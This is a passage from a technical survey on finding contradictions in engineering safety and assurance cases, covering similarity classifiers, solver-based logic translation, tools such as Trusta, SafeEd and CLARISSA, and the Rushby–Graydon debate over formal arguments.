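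Huang compared only the effect and the requirement at the two ends of each chain, assuming that if these agree, everything between them does too. But the hazard in the middle could be wrong even if both ends are right. Huang labelled the 1,488 pairs by hand. Of these, 356 were "consistent" (the sentences shared a term and had related meanings), 122 were "suspect" (they shared a term but had unrelated meanings), and 1,010 were "irrelevant" (they had neither a shared term nor related meanings).

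Huang first tried simple measures of how many characters or words two sentences share, but these could not separate the three labels. Comparing sentences by word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings, worked somewhat better. With the best similarity cut-offs, this method's precision (the share of its answers that are right) averaged 0.53, and its recall (the share of real instances that it finds) averaged 0.37.

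Huang then trained two standard classifiers, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new pair according to the most similar pairs in its training data. The table shows their F-scores, which combine precision and recall, on text that Huang had not simplified.

| Input to the classifier | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores | 0.35 | 0.50 |
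| Word vectors | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.68 |

The best classifier had an average precision of 0.74 and an average recall of 0.71. A program that called every pair irrelevant would have an F-score of about 0.27, so the classifier had clearly learned something, but it may partly have learned to recognise individual sentences. The same effect appears in several pairs, and unless those pairs are all in the training data or all in the test data, the classifier is tested on sentences it was trained on. Recognising sentences might also explain why the word vectors were so much more useful than the similarity scores.

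The labels are a bigger problem. Huang was the only annotator, although a supervisor checked the work, and some labels are hard to defend. One of the failure effects is that the lidar, a laser sensor, provides no information about objects. Huang labelled the requirement "The system shall identify sensor failures" as irrelevant to this effect because the sentences had no similar terms or meaning. But a safety engineer would surely consider it relevant, since a lidar failure is a sensor failure.

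More importantly, none of the three labels means "contradiction". A requirement that the system shall ignore lidar failures, for example, would share a term and a subject with the effect, so Huang's written criteria would make the pair consistent. The study therefore shows that word vectors can help find links between separate texts, which is useful for maintaining a safety case, but it gives no evidence that they can find contradictions.

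### A contradiction that passes every check

The repaired battery case has no structural defects, but it contradicts itself. According to G2, short circuits cannot occur in the battery, and according to G5, they do. The contradiction predates the repairs. The five checks could not find it because they don't use the table column that contains the boxes' text.

Linking the case to engineering documents would not necessarily help. The short circuit analysis and the fuse test report could both exist, be up to date and match the current design. One team might have written G2 when it expected to eliminate short circuits, and another might have added G5 after the plan changed. Each goal has its own evidence, and no rule about links requires anyone to compare the two goals.

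A checker based on similarity could even make matters worse, because it would probably rate G2 and G5 as a good match. Both are about short circuits in the same battery and share most of their important words. To find the contradiction, the checker would have to represent "cannot occur" and "occur" as opposites and detect that both sentences refer to the same battery.

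## Translating claims into logic to test consistency

To find the contradiction in the repaired battery case, a program needs versions of G2 and G5 that it can calculate with. An engineer might write $b$ for the battery and $\mathrm{Short}(b,t)$ for "a short circuit occurs in $b$ at time $t$". G2 and the first half of G5 then become:

$$\text{G2: } \forall t\; \neg\mathrm{Short}(b,t) \qquad\qquad \text{G5: } \exists t\; \mathrm{Short}(b,t)$$

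Here $\forall t$ means "for every time $t$", $\exists t$ means "there is a time $t$" and $\neg$ means "not". A program called a solver tests whether the formulas are satisfiable, meaning that some possible situation makes them all true. No situation makes both of these formulas true, so the solver reports that they are unsatisfiable. The translation slightly weakens G2, because "cannot occur" is a stronger claim than "never occurs", but the weaker version is enough for a contradiction.

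### From sentences to formulas

Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, translated the argument about the control system with three hazards. Each object gets a name, and each property or relation gets a symbol called a predicate. Slightly simplified, the main formulas are:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| H1, H2 and H3 are all the hazards. | $\mathrm{allhazards}(system) = \{H1, H2, H3\}$ |
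| The system handles every hazard. | $\forall h \in \mathrm{allhazards}(system):\ \mathrm{handles}(system, h)$ |
| The fault tree analysis puts H2 at no more than one in a million per year. | $\mathrm{fta}(system, H2) \le 1/1{,}000{,}000$ |
| A system that handles every hazard is safe. | $(\forall h \in \mathrm{allhazards}(system):\ \mathrm{handles}(system, h)) \rightarrow \mathrm{safe}(system)$ |

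Evidence enters the argument through a predicate called good_doc. For example, the formula for the hazard list holds only if the hazard analysis is a good document, and a reviewer who approves the analysis adds the premise that it is. PVS, a verification system from Rushby's employer SRI International, checks the whole argument in seconds and lists the approvals that the proof depends on. If nobody has approved a document that the argument needs, the top claim does not follow, so the formulas can expose missing support as well as contradictions.

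The solver has built-in rules for numbers. If a later analysis put H2 at one in a thousand per year, the solver would find the conflict with the third row without an added rule. But words such as "safe" and "handles" have only the meaning the formulas give them, so any background rule that connects two words has to be a formula too.

Logic with quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") is undecidable in general, meaning no program can settle every question in it. A solver may therefore run out of time or stop without an answer. Rushby expects this to be a minor problem because he thinks safety case arguments are "large, but simple" and use quantifiers only in elementary ways. He recommends SMT solvers, which combine true-or-false reasoning with theories such as arithmetic. In 2010, these could often solve problems with thousands of constraints in seconds.

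### A contradiction in a driver's accident record

Three formulas are enough to translate the claim that Tim has had no accidents, the testimonial about his minor road incident, and the rule that such incidents count as accidents. In them, $e$ is the incident. Lines 1 to 3 are these formulas, and the remaining lines follow from them.

1. $\forall x\,(\mathrm{Involved}(tim,x) \rightarrow \neg\mathrm{Accident}(x))$: nothing that Tim was involved in was an accident (claim).
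2. $\mathrm{Involved}(tim,e) \wedge \mathrm{Minor}(e)$: Tim was involved in $e$, a minor road incident (claim, from the testimonial).
3. $\forall x\,(\mathrm{Minor}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Accident}(x))$: every minor road incident is an accident.
4. $\mathrm{Minor}(e)$, from 2.
5. $\mathrm{Accident}(e)$, from 3 and 4.
6. $\mathrm{Involved}(tim,e)$, from 2.
7. $\neg\mathrm{Accident}(e)$, from 1 and 6.
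8. $\bot$, from 5 and 7.

A solver reaches the same result by searching for a situation in which every line is true. It puts $e$ in place of $x$, which leaves three statements that can each be true or false: Tim was involved in $e$, $e$ was minor, and $e$ was an accident. Line 2 makes the first two true. Line 3 then requires the third to be true and line 1 requires it to be false, so none of the eight combinations satisfies all the lines.

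Without the rule in line 3, the formulas are satisfiable, and the solver can output a situation that fits them, in which $e$ was minor and not an accident. Jon's father could read that and decide whether he accepts it.

In a large case, it is not very helpful to learn only that the formulas are unsatisfiable. Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that is contradictory on its own. Here the core is lines 1 to 3, however many other claims the case contains. Rushby (2013) notes in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* that SRI's solver Yices can produce such cores. Yices can also take a weight for each formula and find the set with the lowest total weight that can be removed to make the rest consistent. The user chooses the weights, though, so the result reflects what the user already trusts and is not evidence about which claim is false.

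### Why a contradiction is worse than a false claim

In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every conclusion. The accident record shows how, in two more lines:

9. $\mathrm{Accident}(e) \vee \mathrm{SafeDriver}(tim)$: $e$ was an accident or Tim is a safe driver. This follows from 5, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true.
10. $\mathrm{SafeDriver}(tim)$, from 7 and 9, because 7 rules out the first option.

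The same two steps would prove that Tim is a dangerous driver, or that he has never sat in a car.

A false claim usually does less damage than a contradiction. If the control system's failure rate for H3 is wrong, the argument about H1 is unaffected. But if two statements about H3 contradict each other, a solver that takes the whole case as its premises can prove anything from them, including that H1 is impossible and that the system is safe. No human reviewer would reason like this, so the danger arises when people rely on a program's verdict that the top claim follows.

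To test whether a claim follows, a solver normally adds the claim's negation to the premises and looks for a situation that fits. If there is none, the claim follows. With contradictory premises there is never one, whatever the claim. A checker therefore needs to run two tests:

| Premises alone | Premises plus the negated top claim | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | The top claim does not follow, and the solver can show a situation in which it fails. |
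| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The top claim follows from premises that could all be true. |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The premises contradict each other, so the proof is worthless. |

A checker that runs only the test in the middle column cannot distinguish the last two rows. The issue comes up in Rushby's 2013 proposal, which lets reviewers switch premises on and off to see which ones the proof needs. Rushby warns that somebody must check that the remaining premises are consistent for every setting. He could do this by inspection in his small example, but he wants software to do it in larger ones.

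### What existing methods detect

Chen and colleagues' tool, Trusta, uses a language model to translate each claim into a formula, which the user can correct. Trusta works upwards from the evidence and includes the formulas for neighbouring claims in each request, which should help the model use the same symbol for the same quantity. The request also specifies standard units, so that one claim is not in metres and another in feet. Trusta then passes each formula to the arithmetic solver Z3, the set solver MONA or the logic programming language Prolog, depending on the type of formula.

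For a claim $F$ with subclaims $F_1$ to $F_n$, all of which it needs, Trusta tests whether this formula is satisfiable:

$$F_1 \wedge F_2 \wedge \dots \wedge F_n \wedge \neg F$$

In one example, a system's response time is its processing time plus its sending time. If processing takes less than 1 second and sending less than 0.5, the total can't reach 2 seconds, so the claim that the response takes less than 2 seconds follows. If the limit on sending is 1.5 seconds instead, Z3 finds a counterexample in which processing takes 0.9 seconds and sending takes 1.4, for a total of 2.3.

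This is the test in the middle column, so a step with contradictory subclaims would pass. In Chen and colleagues' main case study, a warehouse vehicle must brake hard enough to stop before an obstacle but gently enough to keep its load from sliding off. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and has 1 metre left when the brakes engage. It must then decelerate by at least 2 metres per second squared. If the load slides at any deceleration above 1.5 metres per second squared, no braking rate meets both requirements. An argument that claimed to meet both would be contradictory, so Trusta's formula would have no solution and the step would count as sound. Testing the subclaims without $\neg F$ would reveal the contradiction.

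Trusta would not catch contradictions between distant claims, because it tests each claim only with the subclaims directly beneath it. This is enough to show that each step follows, but two subclaims in different branches may never be tested together. Testing the whole case would require putting all the formulas into one solver, which is difficult when some are in Prolog and others are in the languages of Z3 and MONA.

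Chen and colleagues used Trusta with industrial partners in more than a dozen real projects, where it helped them find subtle problems that people had overlooked. This is better evidence than a made-up example, although it does not measure how many problems Trusta missed. In the warehouse study, ChatGPT-4 broke the top claim down into 23 subgoals and 13 pieces of evidence in under two minutes, which measures how fast the model can write an argument rather than how well Trusta can check one.

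Bandur and McDermid (2015), in *Informing Assurance Case Review Through a Formal Interpretation of GSN Core Logic*, use logic to improve human review instead. They translate the core of GSN into logic and identify the conditions that guarantee an argument is internally consistent. They then turn these conditions into questions about an ordinary safety argument, and a reviewer must be able to answer yes to all of them. The engineers who write the case don't need to write formulas.

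When several contexts apply, Bandur and McDermid merge all the contexts' definitions and axioms into one set. This set can be inconsistent even when each context is consistent on its own. For example, one part of the battery case might assume that the battery always stays below 40 degrees, while another assumes that it always runs above 45. A reviewer who read each part separately would see nothing wrong. The logic shows why these questions are the right ones to ask, but experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers answer them correctly in a case with hundreds of claims.

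SafeEd, a tool from the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca, also checks for consistency, but in a narrower sense. According to the *SafeEd System and User Guide*, the tool translates a GSN diagram into description logic, a family of logics for stating which categories things belong to and how they relate. One part of the translation contains the rules of the GSN standard, and the other lists the boxes and arrows in the diagram. A program called Racer then checks whether the two are consistent.

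The original battery case had an arrow from strategy S1 straight to the short circuit analysis. Racer would infer that the analysis is a goal, because the rules allow only goals to support strategies. The diagram lists the analysis as a solution, and nothing can be both, so this is a contradiction. A goal with nothing beneath it would not produce a contradiction, because description logic treats unstated facts as unknown, not false. The user can look for such goals with a query that lists the evidence for each goal. The repaired battery case would pass, because Racer would check only that G2 and G5 are both goals with permitted links. SafeEd's developers have applied it to scenarios with autonomous vehicles, which shows that the translation works on realistic diagrams but not that it can compare claims.

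Yuan and colleagues translated the text inside the boxes into logic. They counted the most frequent terms in the preliminary safety case for European airspace and built a vocabulary from them, with symbols such as isSafe, meetStandard and probabilityOf. They proposed a way to detect each of six fallacies, including circular argument and fallacious composition. To catch appeals to an improper authority, a program would look up each cited standard in a database of the fields where it applies. To catch faulty analogies, it would look for arguments that one system is safe because it resembles another safe system, and check whether the author also claims that the differences are minor. Yuan and colleagues suggested that a faulty analogy may have contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

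None of the six methods tests whether two claims contradict each other, though a solver could use the same vocabulary to do so. Yuan and colleagues also report no detection experiment. They could have tested the rules on the airspace case, for which Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers had already listed 14 fallacies. The vocabulary came from that case, so the test would have favored the method, but it would still have shown whether the rules work on real sentences.

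Murugesan and colleagues observe that most assurance tools still check structure. Their alternative uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can handle several kinds of negation.

### The dispute over formal arguments

Rushby and Graydon disagree about whether translating assurance arguments into logic is worthwhile. Rushby distinguishes logic doubt, which is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, from epistemic doubt, which is about whether the premises are true and complete. He argues that every reasoning step should be deductive, because software can then remove nearly all the logic doubt, letting people concentrate on the premises.

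Rushby's main reason is that people are unreliable at checking long arguments. He imagines someone slightly altering a sound safety case to make it unsound, and asks how confident we could be that a reviewer would notice. He adds that theorem provers have repeatedly found flaws in his own arguments that he had considered "cast iron".

Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, replies that making a step deductive may only move the doubt elsewhere. For example, an argument might say that engineers looked for hazards adequately and dealt with every hazard they found, so they have dealt with every hazard. This is not deductive, because they may have missed one. Changing the first premise to "engineers have found every hazard" makes the argument deductive, but that premise is uncertain for the same reason.

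Rushby grants in a 2015 report that an assurance case as a whole is inductive and can never amount to proof. He wants the doubt to be in the premises, where a reviewer can see it. Moving it there is also useful for detecting contradictions. A later accident report about a new hazard conflicts with the premise "engineers have found every hazard" but may not conflict with "engineers looked for hazards adequately."

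Graydon's larger complaint is that proposals to formalise assurance arguments lack evidence. He searched four digital libraries and selected twenty papers that made such proposals or similar ones, and none gave substantial evidence of a benefit. Eleven proposed translating the content of arguments into symbolic, deductive logic, but only one tried to show that real arguments contain the errors this translation would catch. That paper cited Greenwell and colleagues' study, but Graydon points out that none of the seven kinds of fallacy in the study was strictly a matter of logical form.

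This is a good objection to that paper, but it does not show that formal errors are rare. Graydon's own list of formal fallacies includes incompatible premises, and Greenwell and colleagues left formal fallacies out of their taxonomy. Their short extracts were also the least likely place to find a contradiction between distant branches. It is still unknown how often real cases contain contradictions and how often reviewers miss them. Rushby himself wrote that formalisation is worthwhile only if unsound arguments are a significant hazard in real cases, and that he did not know whether they are.

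Graydon's other objection is that errors can move into the translation, where a solver cannot detect them. In his example, a Prolog program concludes that the fictional Desert Bank is next to a river, because it is a bank and banks are next to rivers. This is equivocation, because one symbol stands for two meanings of "bank". The opposite mistake, using two symbols for the same thing, would make a consistency checker miss a real contradiction. An author can also write a bad rule, such as "if reviewers have read the code and the unit tests pass, the software meets its deadlines", and a proof checker will apply it like any other rule.

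The advocates' own papers contain slips of this kind. In the prose version of the control-system case, the software that protects against H2 needs integrity level 4. Rushby's 2010 formulas require level 5 and state that the software has reached level 5, so the proof succeeds. The number may have been a placeholder, but PVS could not have detected the discrepancy. Yuan and colleagues explain their formula for a *hazard* named h1 as "hardware of system x named as h1".

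One could reply that a written rule is at least easier to criticise than an unwritten one. Anyone who reads the rule about deadlines can see that it is wrong, whereas the same leap in prose might go unnoticed between two paragraphs. Rushby's switchable premises also help reviewers see what depends on what. In his 2013 example, the developers assume that a system which handles H2 and H3 separately also handles them when they occur together. When a reviewer switches this assumption off, the proof of safety fails, which shows that the case depends on it. However, a sceptical reader, rather than the software, raised the possibility of both hazards occurring together, after the proof had succeeded without it.

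Graydon also doubts that people can review the premises in isolation. A measured running time for software may look fine until the reader sees that the argument uses it for a task that other tasks can interrupt. Experts would then have to read the formal part as well, so they would be spared less work than Rushby hopes.

*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) takes a position between the two. It holds that nobody can fully formalise an assurance case, because people have to judge informally whether a formal model matches reality. The tool it presents therefore works inside the proof assistant Isabelle and keeps ordinary text and formal proofs in one document, with explicit links between them. An earlier paper on the tool, *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019), accepts that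 assurance cases are mainly for human readers, and describes how changing a model triggers a recheck of whatever depends on it. Foster and colleagues write that the tool guarantees consistency, but that guarantee can only cover what Isabelle can interpret, so two ordinary sentences could still contradict each other.

The benefits of formalisation also have to outweigh its drawbacks. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors often cannot read formal logic, and Graydon warns that if they misunderstand the argument, formalisation could make a system less safe. In one experiment he suggests, some volunteers would look only for informal fallacies in an argument, while others would look for formal ones too. The difference in time would show how much work a solver could save, and the formal fallacies the volunteers missed would show how many more it could catch. A second experiment would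 compare how quickly and how well people from different professions understand formal and informal versions of the same argument. Rushby had called for experiments on the benefits five years earlier, and Graydon credits him as the only author in the survey to admit candidly that those benefits were still a hypothesis.

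## Checking meaning with domain rules: the CLARISSA tool

CLARISSA (Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance) is a set of tools that turns a whole assurance case into a logic program and tests it against written rules about the subject matter. It can compare claims from distant branches, unlike Trusta, which tests each claim only against the subclaims directly beneath it. CLARISSA is probably the most developed rule-based tool for checking meaning.

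DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded CLARISSA under its Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme. ARCOS aimed to automate the evaluation of evidence about software so that certifiers could quickly determine whether a system's risk was acceptable (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, *DesCert*, 2022). The CLARISSA team included Bloomfield and Rushby, and the tool's assurance cases follow their Assurance 2.0 method.

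In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the tool's two main components. The Assurance and Safety Case Environment (ASCE), Adelard's commercial editor, checks the structure of a case and reports defects such as claims without arguments, missing evidence and missing side-claims. A solver called s(CASP) then checks the meaning of the case.

### From sentences to labels

A solver can't use an ordinary sentence, so whoever writes the case keeps the sentence in each node for human readers and adds three labels, for an object, a property and an environment. The main published example is a case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot. Its top claim is "ArduCopter Software is fit for purpose in its Intended Environment", and the labels are `arducopter_software`, `fit_for_purpose` and `arducopterEnv`. Murugesan and colleagues call this "minimally" formal, a compromise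 between free text and full logic, because full logic takes a long time to learn.

If a node has several objects and properties, the author also chooses how they combine. For objects A and B and properties F and G, the options are:

| Setting | Statements in the exported program |
|---|---|
| Every property links the objects together | F(A,B), G(A,B) |
| All the objects have all the properties | F(A), F(B), G(A), G(B) |
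| The author matches properties to objects one by one | F(A), G(B) |
| Off (the default) | No separate property statements |

For example, "consistent" might relate two requirements documents, while "traceable to test cases" might describe only one of them. The default setting looks risky because the rules for finding contradictions refer to the separate property statements and would apparently skip any node whose author had left the setting off.

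ASCE then exports the case, turning evidence into facts, argument steps into rules, and the top claim and its negation into two queries. In simplified form, the rule for the top claim is that the software is fit for purpose if it has a set of "overarching properties" and a side-claim about those properties, labelled `explored_as_means_of_compliance`, holds. A reviewer might ask whether "explored", which is weaker than "accepted", is enough to justify the step, but s(CASP) applies the rule either way.

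### How an answer set program works

The exported case is an answer set program, which consists of facts and rules. In this made-up example, `:-` means "if" and X stands for any object:

```
battery(main).
battery(spare).
tested(main).
untested(X) :- battery(X), not tested(X).
```

The last line classifies X as untested if X is a battery and nothing in the program proves `tested(X)`. This is default negation, which treats a statement as false when it cannot be proved.

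The solver looks for an answer set, a set of statements that reproduces itself when the rules are applied to it. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025), a benchmark study, includes the standard test for one. Suppose the candidate set is the three facts plus `untested(spare)`:

1. Write out the rule once for each battery.
2. Delete the version for the main battery, because it requires `not tested(main)` and the candidate contains `tested(main)`.
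3. Keep the version for the spare battery, because the candidate does not contain `tested(spare)`. Drop its `not` condition, which leaves `untested(spare) :- battery(spare)`.
4. Work out what follows from the facts and the remaining rule. The result is the three facts plus `untested(spare)`, which matches the candidate, so the candidate is an answer set.

If an engineer adds the fact `tested(spare)`, the conclusion that the spare battery is untested no longer follows. In classical logic, a new premise can never remove a conclusion, but allowing this suits a draft case that gains evidence over time.

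The solver also supports classical negation, which is written with a minus sign and requires a proof that something is false. If there is no report on the spare battery, `not passed(spare)` holds, but `-passed(spare)` holds only if the solver can prove that the battery did not pass.

An integrity constraint is a rule that forbids a combination of statements. The contradiction in the repaired battery case could look like this:

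```
never_shorts(battery).
sometimes_shorts(battery).
false :- never_shorts(X), sometimes_shorts(X).
```

The first two lines represent G2 and G5. Both conditions in the third line hold when X is the battery, so the program has no answer set and the solver reports a conflict. The top claim then has no proof either, which avoids the problem in classical logic that contradictory premises prove everything. Without the third line, the solver would report no conflict, because it treats the two property names as unrelated. *Semantic Analysis of Assurance Cases using s(CASP)* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the method, makes the same point about "good driving habits" and "bad driving habits".

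Unlike many solvers, s(CASP) starts from a query and works backwards through the relevant rules. It can therefore show a fairly short tree of reasons for its answer, which an engineer can read in a web browser.

### Six checks on the ArduCopter case

The ArduCopter case concerns a battery-powered drone that flies surveillance missions within a fixed boundary. The case has three branches, one for each overarching property. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people want, correctness means that the software implements the specification, and innocuity means that the software has no unacceptable effects. Murugesan and colleagues check six properties of such a case.

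A case is *indefeasibly justified* if its top claim follows from the arguments and evidence and no unresolved defeater (a recorded doubt) could change the decision. For ArduCopter, s(CASP) queries whether the software is fit for purpose. If the query fails, the user runs the negated query to see which defeaters are responsible. The team recorded defeaters throughout the case, mostly about weak justifications and missing evidence.

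The *correct use of theories* concerns reusable arguments with blanks, which the team calls theories. One of the four in the ArduCopter case is the argument that a tool can guarantee a property of some code by static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The author filled in the blank for the tool with the Checker Framework. The solver checks that the properties match those in the theory and that each blank contains the right type of thing. It would report an error if the author put a test report where the tool belongs, but it could not determine whether the Checker Framework is good enough to support the guarantee.

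A case is *consistent* if it breaks no consistency rule, which states which properties one object cannot have together in the same environment. The team wrote these rules for ArduCopter as integrity constraints. To check the case against them, s(CASP) runs the query `?- true`, which would always succeed without constraints, so any failure means that the case breaks a rule. The rules contain variables, so a single rule that nothing can be both safe and hazardous covers the software, the battery and every other object in the case.

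An *adequacy* rule lists properties that an object must have together. Under one ArduCopter rule, a case that claims conformance with the testing requirements of DO-178C, a standard for aviation software, must show that the software passed its tests and that the tests cover the requirements and exercise enough of the code's structure. Another rule requires the software to have all three overarching properties. In the published example, `is_innocuous` is missing for `arducopter_software`, and the output of the negated query identifies it. Murugesan and colleagues include this failure to explain the output, so it is not evidence that the tool found a real omission. It does show how the method can go beyond a check of the diagram, since a case missing an entire branch can still have evidence beneath every remaining claim.

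*Completeness* means that every object of a given type has a required property. The ArduCopter rule looks for anything that satisfies `assessment(X), not process_complete(X)`, much as the battery program looked for untested batteries. It found that the security assessment had no `process_complete` label. The author lists the assessments, so the tool cannot report one that the author left out. The 2023 paper on the method gives a similar example about Tim, whose case uses only one of several types of vehicle inspection record. The author can add the other records or delete them from the list. Either change would pass the check, but Jon's father would learn nothing more about the car from the deletion.

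The *compatibility of theories* matters because two theories may each be sound but conflict when an author combines them. DO-178C has several design assurance levels, of which A is the strictest. One ArduCopter rule forbids a case from combining a theory of requirements testing at level C with a theory of code coverage at level A. This combination may be a mistake, but it isn't necessarily a contradiction, since a developer could exceed the coverage requirements while only meeting the testing requirements. A reviewer who sees this alert should therefore check which level applies.

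### Conflicts without a rule

CLARISSA finds only the conflicts that somebody has written a rule for. If a case used 200 properties, there would be 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Almost all of these would be harmless, but an expert would still have to find the ones that matter. Later versions of the case and other cases in the same field can reuse the rules, so the effort becomes more worthwhile over time. However, experts are most likely to write rules for the conflicts they already expect, and a reviewer is more likely to need help with the others.

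The solver also compares labels exactly, so a rule works only if it uses the same labels as the case. Wording varies even within the team's own papers. The 2023 overview calls the third overarching property "acceptability", while Murugesan and colleagues call it "innocuity" and write its label as both `innocuous` and `is_innocuous`. Readers can tell that these terms refer to the same property, but if a rule used one label and the case used another, s(CASP) would wrongly report the property as missing. The problem could be worse in practice than in the ArduCopter study, where the same team wrote the rules and the case. A regulator who brought rules from elsewhere would first have to match their labels to those in the case.

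Environments cause a similar problem. Suppose one claim is that a drone is stable in all weather and another is that it is unstable in a storm:

```
stable(drone, all_weather).
unstable(drone, storm).
false :- stable(X, E), unstable(X, E).
```

The constraint requires the same environment E in both places. `all_weather` and `storm` are different labels, so the solver misses the contradiction. Leaving the environment out of the rule would fix this example, but it would cause false alarms for compatible claims about different weather. A better solution is to add a background rule that anything stable in all weather is stable in a storm:

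```
stable(X, storm) :- stable(X, all_weather).
```

The solver can now derive `stable(drone, storm)`, so the constraint detects the conflict. But somebody has to describe how the environments overlap as well as which properties conflict.

### Who assigns the labels

In the 2023 version, people entered every label by hand. This is tedious for a case with hundreds of nodes, so the team later added open-source language models to ASCE to suggest labels from the text. Murugesan and colleagues describe this support as limited. *Assuring Transformative Technologies* (Bloomfield, 2024) reports about 96% accuracy in translating anonymised claims from real cases into formal ones. Errors tended to occur when a claim was too general to interpret without more context.

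A later experiment had a lower success rate. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, used Google's Gemini Pro to translate 285 real claims into triples of subject, verb and object. These triples resemble CLARISSA's labels but have no slot for the environment. The model then turned each triple back into a phrase for comparison with the original claim.

| Result | Claims | Share |
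|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Meaning preserved, with minor differences | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

The 96% and 87% success rates may not be directly comparable, since the two tests could have used different claims and scoring. Even the lower error rate would make contradictions harder to find, because both claims in a pair have to keep their meaning in translation. If errors were independent, this would happen for about 92% of pairs at the 2024 rate and about 76% at the 2025 rate. Some pairs with altered claims would still conflict, however, because the lost detail might be irrelevant to the contradiction.

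Many of the errors were lost qualifications. For example, Gemini reduced "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities" and dropped the clause "necessary to support safe operations" from another claim. Dropping a qualification that makes two claims compatible can produce a false alarm.

Gemini also introduced abbreviations, such as ALARP for "as low as reasonably practicable". The meaning stays the same for a human reader, but if Gemini abbreviated the phrase in one claim and not in another, the solver would treat the two forms as different properties. Bloomfield also recommends a standard form for negation, which is especially important for detecting contradictions such as the one between G2 and G5.

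Translating the triples back into phrases does not catch every error. One "claim" was only a title, "Threat assessment by system architecture", so the model had to supply a verb. Bloomfield points out that if the model had wrongly chosen "is adequate" instead of "is performed", the reconstructed phrase would have repeated the mistake and seemed to confirm it. The program would then contain a claim of adequacy that nobody had made. Bloomfield suggests screening out titles and complicated sentences for a person to review first. A claim that is hard to translate may also need attention because it could be too complex or lack context.

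### The evidence that the checks work

The published evidence for CLARISSA's checks is mostly examples and opinions. The 2023 workshop paper calls its preliminary results promising. Murugesan and colleagues report that people who write and assess assurance cases gave positive feedback in evaluations on industrial case studies in aviation and nuclear power. Neither paper reports how many known contradictions the tool found or missed, or how often it raised false alarms.

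The feedback is some evidence that the output is useful and that the method can fit into engineers' work. It is weak evidence about contradictions the tool misses, though, because users cannot report a contradiction that neither they nor the tool noticed.

Some of the case studies also tested other parts of CLARISSA. Bloomfield's 2024 slides describe a nuclear study based on HARDENS, a demonstration project for a reactor protection system. The study covered theories, defeaters and argument generation, but not the export to Prolog, the language on which the s(CASP) solver is based. That version of the study therefore provides no evidence about whether s(CASP) can find contradictions in a nuclear case.

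It is also unclear how well the method works at full scale. The team made the solver's search more efficient because of concerns about large programs, but Murugesan and colleagues still list analyzing large cases built from several complex theories as future work.

### Later versions

The team's later paper, *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues), refines how the solver handles doubts by giving each claim one of three values: true, false or unproved. Suppose a reviewer of the battery case suspects the fuse may be too slow and records this as a doubt. Until someone investigates it, the doubt is unproved, and so are the claim it targets and the claims above that depend on it. If engineers refute the doubt, the claim can become true again. If they confirm it, the claim stays unproved, or becomes false if the doubt was its exact negation. Strong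 evidence against a claim can also make it false. The three values let an engineer distinguish a claim that has lost its support from one that the evidence contradicts.

Varadarajan and colleagues also connected CLARISSA to a system that reruns checks when software changes. They simulated an update that made a program depend on log4j, a software library with a known security vulnerability. The system detected the changed files and reran the code analysis, which found that a security property no longer held. CLARISSA then generated an argument against the affected claim and attached it to the case. Comparing the existing claims with each other would have missed this conflict, because it was between an old claim and new evidence.

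The Synthesis Assistant generated this argument and can also build whole cases. A user supplies a formal top claim, a description of the system, a set of theories, the available evidence and possible defeaters, and the program produces candidate arguments. For HARDENS, Bloomfield found that ten generic theories could explain the core of the case. Generating arguments this way could reduce mismatched labels, because the labels would come from a shared set of theories, but a mistake in a theory would appear in every case that used it.

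In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) still presents the expected benefits of the Synthesis Assistant as hypotheses to test. One is that reviewers will concentrate on whether the theories are valid and relevant, since software will have assembled the rest. Bloomfield lists several reasons for doubt. A field may have no formal theories to reuse, in which case generating the argument saves no time. Checking a theory may require as much understanding as checking the case itself. And a generated case may be internally coherent but have little connection to how the system operates, and no consistency rule would detect this.

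## Doubts about an argument and language models that write them

A case can be free of contradictions and still give a reviewer good reason to doubt it. Safety engineers call stated doubts defeaters and classify them by what they attack. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the supporting statements to the claim. Some authors add an undermining defeater, which attacks the evidence.

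Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, give examples of doubts that rebut, undermine and undercut. "Unless the valve is stuck" rebuts the claim that a valve will open. The possibility that engineers tested a different system from the one they deployed undermines the evidence that all tests passed. The possibility of an overlooked doubt undercuts the inference that a claim is true because every doubt about it has an answer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that all safety engineers question their own arguments, but often implicitly, so later reviewers can't see which doubts they considered.

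### How a doubt differs from a contradiction

A checker finds contradictions by comparing statements already in the case, but a defeater usually brings in something the case doesn't mention. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with an electrician who has installed a light. The case argues that the light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, with a side-claim that nothing else needs checking.

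A reviewer objects that the light might work today and fail next week. This calls the side-claim into question without contradicting anything in the case, which doesn't mention next week. The reviewer lists three ways the light could soon fail: the bulb wears out, the switch breaks or the wiring deteriorates. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED addresses the first. Nobody has investigated the other two, so the side-claim is unsupported, and therefore the top claim is too. To repair the case, the author has to add an argument about the future, whereas a contradiction would require correcting or withdrawing a statement.

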